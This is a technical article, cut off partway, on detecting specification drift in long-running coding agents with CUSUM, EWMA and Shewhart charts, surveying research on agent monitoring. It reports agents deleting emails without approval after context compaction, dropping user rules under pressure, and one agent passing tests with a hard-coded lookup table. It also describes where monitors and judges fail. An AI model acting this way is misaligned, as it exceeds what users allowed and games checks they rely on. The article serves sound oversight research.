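# Detecting specification drift in long-running coding agents with CUSUM and control charts

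## Specification drift in coding agents, and what a control chart does

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a user's request. Specification drift is a lasting departure from the user's current instructions. It can build up over hundreds of steps even when each step looks reasonable on its own. Control charts are statistical tools that factory inspectors developed for a similar problem. They plot a series of measurements and raise an alarm when the measurements shift by more than their ordinary variation explains. For a coding agent, a control chart would plot one number per step and warn of drift while the agent is still working.

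### The agent, the session and the step

Most widely used coding agents run the same basic loop. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it from the source code of OpenAI's Codex and also finds it in Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and Gemini CLI. The model receives the request and the record so far, writes out some reasoning, and calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is a step. The full ordered record is the session, which many papers call a trajectory.

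The record grows with every step, but a model can read only a limited number of tokens (fragments of words) at a time, called its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single run on some current benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens, more than many windows hold. To stay within the window, the program running the agent uses context compaction. It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the session, then discards the older material and continues from the summary. Most programs do this when the window is 90 to 95% full, but some do it much sooner. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. A long session may therefore contain many compactions, and after each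 one the agent may be working from a paraphrase of the user's request.

### What counts as drift

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines hundreds of sessions that engineers at Meta had marked with a "Dislike" and sorts the failures into specification drift, reasoning problems and tool call failures. It defines specification drift as any deviation from the user's original requirements, whether the agent does not follow instructions or makes changes that nobody requested. In the paper's example, a user asks for a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent gathers the changes and reads the code by hand.

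This definition is too broad for monitoring over time because it includes a single slip that the agent corrects at the next step. The word "original" is also a problem, since users change their minds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, handle this better with the side constraint, a user's requirement about how to do the task. It stays in force until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. If the user asks the agent at step 200 to rewrite the database layer, the rewrite is not drift, although almost any measurement of the agent's activity will jump at that point.

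Misreading the request at the outset is another kind of failure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly pushed back. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of these episodes, often because the request left something unspecified. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll when the developer wanted page-by-page navigation. If an agent misreads the request at the first step and keeps to that reading, its behaviour is wrong throughout but never shifts, so a method that looks for change relative to the start of the session won't detect the error.

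Violations of an explicit constraint were more common, at 38.33% of episodes (an episode can carry several labels). These are closer to drift, but the label does not show whether the agent had obeyed the constraint earlier. The best match for drift is the cause that Tang and colleagues call context loss, where the agent fails to carry forward something already settled, such as a choice of interface style. They assigned it to only 4.30% of episodes, but the true share is probably higher. The cause was impossible to determine in 26.85% of cases, and another 36.49% went into a residual category for clear instructions that the agent failed to follow. The model that assigned causes also matched expert labels only 72% of the time.

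Falling code quality is also distinct from drift, so measuring code quality is a poor way to measure drift. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, observe that code can pass its test suite and still become progressively harder to extend. An agent may write steadily worse code that does exactly what the user asked, or clean code that does something else. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, constraint violations and faulty implementations occurred together at only 0.71 times the rate expected by chance.

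### How often agents drift, and how far

Nanda and colleagues ran language-model classifiers over about 42,800 sessions from five weeks of production traffic at Meta. They also compared two Anthropic models from late 2025.

| Class of misbehaviour | What the agent does | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions (drift) | Ignores constraints, feedback or details of the request | 15.95% | 18.69% | 13.19% |
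| Unrequested changes (drift) | Edits things outside the request | 6.62% | 6.55% | 5.2% |
| Infinite loops (reasoning) | Repeats calls or edits without progress | 5.21% | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Tool call failures | Keeps sending invalid calls or ignores errors | 14.02% | 10.99% | 11.08% |
| Any of these | | 29.2% | | |

Since one session can fall into several classes, the share with some form of specification drift lies between 16% and 22.6%. The classifiers had to reach a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the flags may be false. Both forms of drift were less common with Opus 4.5, but loops were more common. There is no reason to expect the same percentages from the models of late 2026.

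Wink is a monitor that runs beside the agent. At fixed intervals, a second model reads the session so far, identifies any misbehaviour and inserts a corrective instruction. In one trial with a check every five steps, it flagged 18.61% of 3,864 checks with corrections switched off and 15.14% of 4,168 with them on. After a single correction for specification drift, a judging model found that the agent had recovered in 87.83% of cases. Without corrections, a monitor that interrupted the user at every flag would do so at almost one check in five, which is a good reason to let evidence accumulate before raising an alarm. The sessions in that trial were short, averaging five or six checks, or somewhat under thirty steps.

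*When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Purdue University study, measures how much of the specification goes missing, which a label on a whole session does not show. The researchers gave the same agents the same job in two ways. They drew 20 machine-learning papers at random, ten each from ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, and broke the methods into 371 components that can be checked in code. In one condition, the agent received the complete paper in a single prompt. In the other, it never saw the paper, and a script of about 60 coding requests revealed the design piece by piece, from a deliberately vague idea to the published method. Claude Code and Codex worked through all 20 papers under both conditions, for a total of 80 runs.

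The comparison is fair only if the agent could have known what to build. An audit of the scripts found that 358 of the 371 components could be recovered from the visible requests, although on average the requests stated only two thirds of them outright. A judging model then inspected each final repository and scored every component from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful). The mean of these scores measures how much of the specification's meaning the repository preserves. To measure structure, Yan and colleagues computed the share of public functions and other symbols from the standalone modules that the later integration code reuses. The combined score weights the two measures equally: combined = ½ × (meaning ÷ 4) + ½ × structure.

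| Agent and condition | Meaning (0–4) | Structure (0–1) | Combined (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, specification at once | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, over about 60 requests | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Codex, specification at once | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, over about 60 requests | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

Claude Code produced a more faithful result from a single prompt than from a specification given in pieces on 16 of 20 papers, and Codex did so on 14 of 20. Both agents lost about half of their structural reuse when the specification came in pieces. Codex lost almost no meaning, while loss of meaning accounts for about a third of Claude Code's combined gap.

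One run shows how such a loss happens. By turn 40 of 97, the requests had specified an update rule with three parallel parts, and the agent had written it as a separate module. When the agent later consolidated the model, it bypassed that module, dropped one of the three updates and changed the form of another. The component scored 2, whereas the same platform kept all three parts and scored 4 when it had the whole paper in the prompt. The agents' own tests did little to reveal this kind of failure. Across the runs, their pass rate correlated only weakly with faithfulness, because they check the program the agent wrote, which may no longer be the one the user described.

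The study compares end results, and Yan and colleagues state that they did not measure drift inside a session. Some of the gap may not be drift, because an agent that never pieced together a design scattered over 60 requests had it wrong from the start. Yan and colleagues also tested a remedy. They kept an external record of the project's commitments and gave the agent a brief drawn from it before each coding turn. Claude Code's meaning score rose to 3.000, recovering 90% of what it had lost, which suggests that poor tracking explains much of the loss.

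### The course of drift within a session

A detector's design depends on how drift develops, and the evidence on that comes mostly from constructed experiments. The sharpest changes follow compaction. Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After one compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction to wait and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction, violations fell to 13 in 100.

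In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same break across seven models and nine tasks. Each task set a rule early on, such as a ban on email to outside addresses, and ended with a request that would violate it. No model violated a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For 81 of these episodes, three judging models voted on whether the rule had survived the summary. The violation rate was 40% when they judged the rule missing and zero when they judged that it had survived. A further test on GLM-5.1 separated the effect of losing the rule from that of context length. The model obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, violated it 60% of the time when working from a summary that omitted it, and obeyed it again once Chen put it back.

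These conditions are harsh because the summaries had a tight word budget and every session ended with a temptation. In ordinary work, a lost rule may do no harm for a long time because the agent does nothing that the rule applies to. In that case, the agent loses the rule many steps before the first visible sign of drift, and no measurement of behaviour can detect the loss before that sign appears.

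With repeated compaction, rules disappear gradually rather than in a single step. Salle and colleagues tracked three anti-cheating rules through long runs of ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent rebuilds a program from its behaviour and documentation. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a rule once it has been dropped. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51. A rule's absence from the summary does not mean that the agent has broken it. In these runs the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules cannot explain when it started.

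Studies disagree about how much a summary loses in practice. Wang and colleagues planted constraints in long conversations and found that 17% survived on average. No compaction method they tested kept more than 28.6% of another 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding sessions. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real Claude Code sessions and found 81% of 269 user constraints intact after the next compaction. Most of the summarisers in the first study were small or open-weight models, which probably explains much of the difference. The mix of constraints also matters. In the Claude Code sessions, compaction lost 6.2% of feature requirements, compared with 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can recover what it is building by re-reading its files, but a request to keep away from some directory usually exists only in the conversation.

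Drift can also begin in the first steps, without any compaction. Experiments on this go back to a 2025 technical report by Rauno Arike and colleagues, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. An agent traded stocks in a simulation and was assigned a goal of either profit or low emissions, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards the other. Several models drifted towards the other goal over long runs. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested for similar drift in software development. An agent in OpenCode received 12 requests for functionality in random order, under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. The pairs of values were utility and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. In half of the experiments, comments in the codebase contradicted the instruction,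 ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice of legal action. A pattern search of the finished code showed whether the agent had complied. Three models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, did ten runs of each experiment.

GPT-5 mini gave the clearest result. It was told to skip a security check for speed, while the comments argued for the check. Its violation rate rose with the number of requests and reached 100% by the ninth. Pressure mattered more than length. When told to export raw user records, the same model almost always complied if the codebase was neutral, but violated the instruction nearly every time if the comments appealed to privacy. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy far more readily than instructions that favoured them. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern on privacy. There was less drift without pressure.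 GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 did violate the convenience instruction increasingly often, but a judging model found no sign of intent, and Saebo and colleagues suspect the models simply failed to follow it.

Because the comments were in the code from the start, a chart that used the first requests as its baseline would have included part of the decline in it. The published curves are averages over ten runs, with each request counted as either a violation or not. Ten agents that each switch abruptly at different times produce the same smooth average as ten agents that decline gradually, so distinguishing the two would require data from the individual runs.

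Newer models have resisted this kind of pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading simulation and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when other models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. If a user resumes an old session with another model, the work may be off course from the new model's first step.

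By contrast, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift levels off. The study compared the word-by-word predictions of three small and mid-sized open-weight models with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for behaviour true to the goal. It measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Over the turns of a conversation, the divergence D fluctuated around a stable level. The researchers regressed its change from one turn to the next on its current value, ΔD = a + bD, and interpreted a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards the level −a/b. Reminders of the goal lowered that level, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

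The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because values that scatter at random around a fixed mean also give a negative slope, as a high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Much of the divergence may also reflect a constant difference in style between two models rather than drift. The conversations were short, eight turns in one of the two tasks, and in the other task the models played customers of a shop or an airline instead of writing code. Drift in coding agents may still settle too, which would matter for detection because any method that compares each step only with the recent past would treat a score that rises early and then stays level as normal.

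### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, drew the first control chart in 1924. Parts from a production line never measure exactly the same. Readjusting the machine after every small deviation makes the output more erratic, but never readjusting it lets a worn tool spoil thousands of parts. Shewhart distinguished the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation that has a specific cause worth looking for. His chart shows the measurements in order, with a line at their normal mean and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. The mean and standard deviation come from a reference period when the inspector believes production was free of trouble. The process is in control as long as the values vary only as they did in that period, and a value outside the limits raises an alarm.

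A Shewhart chart compares each value with its limits separately. It catches a large jump at once, but a small lasting shift can go unnoticed for a long time because every value may stay within the limits. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in a paper called *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. A CUSUM chart adds up the values' departures from the reference average. Ordinary ups and downs largely cancel, whereas small departures in the same direction accumulate until their sum passes an alarm limit. For a coding agent, the measurements would be a drift score computed at each step, and the reference period would consist of steps or whole sessions believed free of drift.

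Any such chart can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, when chance alone carries the values over the limit, or it can detect a real drift late. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the drift and the alarm. Page also introduced the usual measure of the first error, the average run length, which is the expected number of measurements before an alarm if the process is still in control. A good chart combines a long average run length with a short delay. Raising the alarm limit on a given chart lengthens both, so the user gets fewer needless interruptions but a drifting agent works longer before anyone is told.

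## Choosing what to measure at each step

A control chart uses only the drift score to monitor a session. If that score behaves the same whether or not the agent is following its instructions, the chart will raise alarms as often in sessions without drift as in sessions with it, and changing the type of chart or the alarm limit can't fix this.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts the choice of score in general form. Each interaction is a triple Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), made up of the context given to the model, its response, and any feedback from a user or a tool. For a coding agent, one such triple is a step. The score is a function of the latest step and the history before it:

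Sₜ = φₜ(Xₜ, Fₜ₋₁)

Here Fₜ₋₁ stands for everything on record up to the previous step. The function turns a session's text, code and tool results into a series of numbers on which sequential tests can run. Xie's paper is conceptual, reports no experiments and offers no universal score. The formula does require that the score at step t use only what is known by step t, so the score cannot depend on whether the finished program works or be rescaled by the highest and lowest values of the whole session. The function may change from step to step, so it can account for a rule that the user adds or withdraws midway.

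### Rules checked by program

Scripts can check whether an agent is following many of its instructions. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) lists editing a file outside an agreed boundary and deleting a test among the failures, and a script can find both in the list of changed files. The pattern search that Saebo and colleagues used was a check of this kind. In the privacy experiment, it read the value of one parameter in the agent's data-export calls. Such scripts use almost no compute, give the same answer every time and can run after every edit.

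*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents this way on a large scale, using 100 software projects, each built over five to ten requests, with about 13 rules to check per request. Scripts check the objective rules, and a second agent that can inspect the repository checks the rest. The scripts agreed with human assessors on 92.1% of 164 sampled items.

For each request, the study reports the share of rules satisfied and a strict score that is 1 only if the agent satisfied every rule. For GLM-5.2, the best model tested, the share fell from 85.8% over the first two requests to 76.1% over the ninth and tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 81.6% to 58.2%. Some of this decline may not be drift, because later requests add and replace rules, and only the longer projects reach a ninth request. Agents also followed replaced rules less reliably than new ones.

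The strict score is much less useful for a chart. GLM-5.2 started at 27.6% and ended at 2.6%, and most models were at zero after the sixth request, so their scores could not fall any further. Low strict scores are almost inevitable when the list of rules is long. With 13 rules and an 80.4% chance of satisfying each, GLM-5.2 would satisfy all of them only about 6% of the time if failures were independent. The actual average was 12.7%, which suggests that failures tend to occur together.

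A scripted checker misses faults that its rules don't cover, and a rule that describes only one way of doing a job will raise false alarms when an agent uses another. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests such a checker on a simulated customer-support desk, where a fixed script produces correct runs and a program inserts one known fault into each copy. A checker with eight rules caught every example of four fault types and none of the other two. One of the missed types was a wrong tool call, in which the agent fetched the order again instead of the refund policy. Mohammadi then added a ninth rule that required the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 of these faults and flagged no correct run, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the first eight rules had passed.

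### The pass rate on visible tests

The project's test suite is the most obvious ready-made score, since coding agents often run it anyway. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows how little it can reveal. The researchers asked agents to build 30 systems programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, and gave them a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. A second set, hidden from the agents, combines those features in ways the specification requires. The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one.

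Pass rates on the visible tests were close to perfect almost everywhere. For Claude Code, pass rates on the hidden tests were still roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower under all three strategies for choosing which version of the code to refine next. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates also tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

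In the most extreme case, Codex built a C "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers from a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A chart of the visible pass rate would have shown a large improvement when the agent stopped building a compiler.

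Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed in combination. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore reflects limited skill as well as departures from the request. Adding combined tests to the visible set narrowed the gap in some tasks and widened it in others. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, while the compiler gap grew by 25.

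A user could hold back some tests and run them at intervals without showing the agent the results. But someone has to write those tests, and they would cover only what the program does, while many instructions concern how the agent should work. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 met every functional requirement in 37% of finished projects but satisfied every rule in only 8.7% of turns.

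### Verdicts from a second model

A second model can judge instructions that no script can check, such as "keep the design simple". It can also return a grade instead of a pass or fail. How much the grade is worth depends on what the judge reads and what it is asked. Mohammadi tested several judges on 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones:

| Judge | Correct runs flagged | Faulty runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
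|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reads the request and final reply | 33% | 61.3% | +0.163 |
| 14B model, checks each step | 0% | 85.7% | +0.829 |
| Majority of three such step-by-step verdicts | 1% | 84.3% | +0.813 |
| 8B model, checks each step | 100% | 99.0% | −0.012 |

Paired discrimination is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the correct runs Mohammadi made them from. The pairing matters because the reply-only judge flagged correct runs far more often for some kinds of request than for others. Four fault types leave the final reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for those faulty runs as for the correct ones. Its paired discrimination on them was zero, even though it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, which could be mistaken for partial detection.

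Suppose a share q of the work is faulty, and the judge flags faulty work at rate r and sound work at rate f. The expected flag rate on the chart is f + q(r − f), so when drift raises q, the flag rate rises by only r − f times as much. If we take paired discrimination as the estimate of r − f, a 20-point rise in faulty work would raise the step-by-step judge's flag rate by about 17 points and the reply-only judge's by about 3. The 8B model's flag rate would not change, even though it catches 99% of faults.

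The wording of the question also affects what the judge detects. When the 14B model saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply, its discrimination on faults that leave the reply unchanged was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was asked to check each step. Even the step-by-step judge rarely noticed when the reply promised the customer something the record didn't support. For a coding agent, this suggests asking about each rule separately and checking claims such as "all tests pass" against the log. The runs were short and the models small, so larger judges may well do better. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

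Cost limits how often a judge can run. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. Reading one run cost $0.05, or $0.18 when a model also wrote task-specific rules for the judge. Those runs averaged between about 5,000 and 16,000 tokens. Rereading the whole record after every step costs far more, because the number of tokens read grows with the square of the session's length. At 400 tokens a step, a 300-step session contains 120,000 tokens, but a judge that rereads it after each step reads about 18 million. It is much cheaper to judge every few steps, as Wink does, or to show the judge only the current rules and the latest change. A hosted judge may also change without notice, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out, and this would shift the score even if the agent stayed the same.

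### Similarity to instructions or examples

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar their texts are, with 1 for the closest match. Using this score to compare each step with the instructions is fast and requires no hand-written rules, but the score depends more on wording than on meaning.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their similarity is below 0.60. The guard caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, all of which scored above 0.83. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The guard did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", where the altered versions usually scored closer to the original than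 faithful rewordings did. A compaction summary can weaken an instruction in the same way, so cosine similarity is a poor test of whether the instruction survived. The audit used small test sets and a single deployed system. Some other embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when Frias held the amount of shared wording constant, but putting one of the best of them into the guard did not fix the guard.

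Another approach compares a text with examples of good and bad behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a plugin for Claude Code and other agents that does this with short first-person sentences called anchors. A positive anchor might describe checking a deployment by loading the live page, and a negative one might describe assuming success because the service is running. For a text q, the program finds the three closest anchors of each kind, averages their cosine similarities using adjustable weights, and subtracts:

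drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q)

Low values indicate drift, despite the name. A value below −0.032 triggers an alert, as does a similarity of 0.538 or more to any single negative anchor. Scoring takes about 164 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Wang reports accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen good example scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A score unrelated to the label gives an AUC of 0.5. Anchors phrased as general maxims reached 0.51 on 100 prompts written for the purpose. Rewriting them as concrete actions raised this to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. The final figure of 0.92 overstates accuracy on new prompts, as Wang acknowledges, because it came after adding ten anchors modelled on prompts that the system had misclassified. The abstract also gives 0.83 for held-out prompts from real Claude Code sessions,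 but the section on that test contains no results, only a note that they will come later.

The more serious limitation here is that Nautilus Compass scores the user's prompts. A low score means the user asked for something that resembles a known bad habit, regardless of what the agent then does. An agent that works for 200 steps between prompts would also add only one point to the chart. The same formula could score the agent's own messages, but the reported accuracy would not apply to them.

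### Behavioural telemetry

The program that runs the agent can record at every step which tools the agent calls, how often it retries, how many files it opens and how long its outputs are. This takes almost no extra work, and nobody has to translate the instructions into checks. These measurements work best for detecting loops and repeated tool failures, which Wink counts separately from specification drift.

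Some telemetry comes closer to measuring compliance. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with a four-phase plan for repairing software (navigate, reproduce, patch and validate). It separately scores skipped phases, phases out of order and activity outside the plan. But the plan comes from the agent framework, SWE-agent, not the user, so an agent could complete all four phases in order while patching a file the user had told it to leave alone.

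Telemetry can also change sharply when the agent has broken no rule. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a single bare command, either after part of a real coding session or after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, several models wrote much longer answers, some more than ten times as long, but still passed the format check. More elaborate measures, such as how surprising an action is given the previous ones, have a similar weakness. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) calculates how strongly each message shapes the next, and states that this does not show whether the task succeeded.

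### Questions put to a copy of the session

Ding and colleagues' main method is to question the agent without disturbing its work. At chosen points, they copy the session's context, add a request to set the coding task aside, and ask a fixed question, such as what the model's favourite programming language is. They then discard the copy, so the question never enters the original session. A second model grades the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The score is the average grade after filler text minus the average grade after the real session.

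There are 25 such questions, and the collection contains 57 real sessions, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex. When 23 models continued from the same Claude Code session, 17 showed a gap of at least 0.30 on the five questions about coding. Across all 57 sessions, the average for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average was positive. The gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly, so a chart that used the start of the session as its reference period would detect little.

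This score measures persona, or how the model talks about itself. A model can name Python as its favourite language and still obey every instruction. Material from unrelated sessions produced a similar effect, so the effect is less likely to be linked to any particular user's request. Ding and colleagues also state that they have not checked their score against an instruction-following benchmark.

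The copying procedure could be more useful if a monitor asked the copy about the user's rules, such as which directories it must not edit. Before the agent had a chance to break a rule, a wrong answer could reveal that compaction had erased it. Ding and colleagues did not test such questions, and an agent may recite a rule correctly and still break it. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process the copied context for each question. With the study's roughly 30,000 characters of context, 25 questions require about 750,000 characters of input at each checkpoint. Asking a few questions after each compaction would take less compute than asking a full set every few steps.

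### Example: a refactoring request with five rules

Suppose that a user asks an agent to split a large billing module into smaller files and sets five rules:

1. Edit only files under `billing/`.
2. Leave the tests in `billing/tests/` unchanged.
3. Keep the name and parameters of every public function.
4. Move code without rewriting its logic.
5. Delete `billing/legacy.py` once every function has moved out of it.

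Scripts can check the first two rules from the list of changed files, and the third by comparing the functions with the starting version. The fourth needs a second model, which compares the old and new code and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. A simple script can also check the fifth, but that rule applies only late in the task. Computing the score after each edit makes sense, because reading a file or running the tests doesn't change the repository, so scoring those steps would only repeat the last value.

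Each check can cover either the latest edit or the current repository. If the agent alters a test at edit 20 and never restores it, a check of the latest edit fails once, but a check of the repository fails from then on. Drift is a lasting departure from the specification, so checking the repository is the better choice, although it makes each score depend heavily on the one before.

For rules that do not always apply, Barke and colleagues attach a guard, a condition that decides whether to check the rule at a given step. If the condition is false, the result is "skip". The simplest score is then the share of checked rules that the agent satisfies. The table compares it with a score that always counts all five rules:

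| After edit | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Share of checked rules | All five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10: all in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | skip | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20: agent alters a test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | skip | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 25: a file cannot be parsed | 1 | 0 | missing | 1 | skip | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 30: agent partly rewrites a function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | skip | 0.63 | 0.70 |
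| 41: logic restored, old file deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At edits 20, 25 and 41, the only known violation is the altered test. The share of checked rules nevertheless moves from 0.75 to 0.67 and then to 0.80, purely because the number of checks changes. A chart would treat these movements as real. The score in the last column avoids them:

Sₜ = 1 − Σ wᵢbᵢₜ

Here bᵢₜ is the extent to which rule i is broken after edit t, from 0 to 1, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A rule that doesn't apply yet counts as unbroken, and a rule whose check is missing keeps its last known value.

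Carrying old values forward can hide a problem if the agent's behavior causes checks to go missing. Saebo and colleagues recorded a refused request as neither compliance nor violation, which is reasonable for their purpose. But on a chart that carries old values forward, an agent that refused more and more requests would look steady. The number of missing checks should therefore be recorded separately.

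The late rule should begin checking at the edit after the one that moves the last function. If it begins as soon as that function has moved, the agent fails the check before it can delete the old file. Waiting until the agent announces that it has finished would be too late to use the chart to interrupt its work.

With equal weights, one broken rule lowers the score by 0.20. If tampering with tests worries the user most, rule 2 could have a weight of 0.40 and the others 0.15 each. Preferably, the user sets these weights before the session starts. Each violation counts for less when the list is longer. With 13 equally weighted rules, one failure lowers the score by less than 0.08. A script should block any action that the user cannot tolerate even once, such as deleting production data, and the average should leave it out.

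A good agent may also score 1.00 after every edit in the reference period. The standard deviation is then zero, so a chart that measures departures in standard deviations cannot be computed. The normal spread has to come from a larger set of past sessions that includes occasional slips, or from grading rules such as the fourth on a finer scale.

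## Computing the charts: Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM

Once every step has a drift score, each chart takes only a line or two of arithmetic. We first assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, because this lets us calculate how often a chart raises false alarms and how quickly it detects a shift. Real drift scores do not meet these conditions. For example, if a score has a mean of 0.90, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a maximum of 1.00, a normal distribution would put 16% of its values above the maximum.

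Since drift lowers the score, it is convenient to measure how far each score falls below normal, in standard deviations:

dₜ = (μ − Sₜ) ÷ σ

Without drift, dₜ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If drift lowers the average score by δ standard deviations, the mean of dₜ rises to δ and its standard deviation stays at 1.

### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm at step t if dₜ is above 3 or below −3. A user who cares only about drift can drop the second condition, since an unusually high score is no reason to interrupt the agent. With a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the chart then raises an alarm only for a score below 0.60.

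Because the chart tests each score separately, every step has the same chance p of raising an alarm while the process is in control, and the average run length is 1/p. For the two-sided chart, p is 0.27%, which gives 370 steps. A shift of three standard deviations puts the new mean on the limit, so half of the scores cross it and the alarm takes two steps on average. A shift of one standard deviation raises p to only 2.3%, and the alarm takes 44 steps on average.

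*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that, at a given rate of false alarms, a Shewhart chart has the highest possible chance of raising an alarm on the first score after a change. The chart suits sudden, large failures.

Inspectors often make the chart more sensitive with extra rules, such as an alarm after seven consecutive values on the same side of the mean. These rules catch small shifts sooner, but chance alone produces a run of seven about once every 127 steps. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, warns that such rules drastically shorten the average run length and recommends charts that carry past values forward instead.

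### The EWMA chart

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a running average that S. W. Roberts introduced into quality control. It starts at Z₀ = μ, and each new score moves it a little:

Zₜ = λSₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score. A score m steps old has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵐ. With λ = 0.2, the latest three scores carry about half the total weight and the latest ten carry 89%. At λ = 1 the chart becomes a Shewhart chart, while a small λ makes it behave more like a CUSUM.

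An average varies less than single scores do, so its limits can be tighter:

μ ± Lσ √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

L sets the width of the limits, as the 3 does in a Shewhart chart. The term in square brackets narrows the limits over the first few steps, when the average has had little time to move away from μ, and then approaches 1. For λ = 0.2, the limits settle at a third of the width that the same L would give for single scores.

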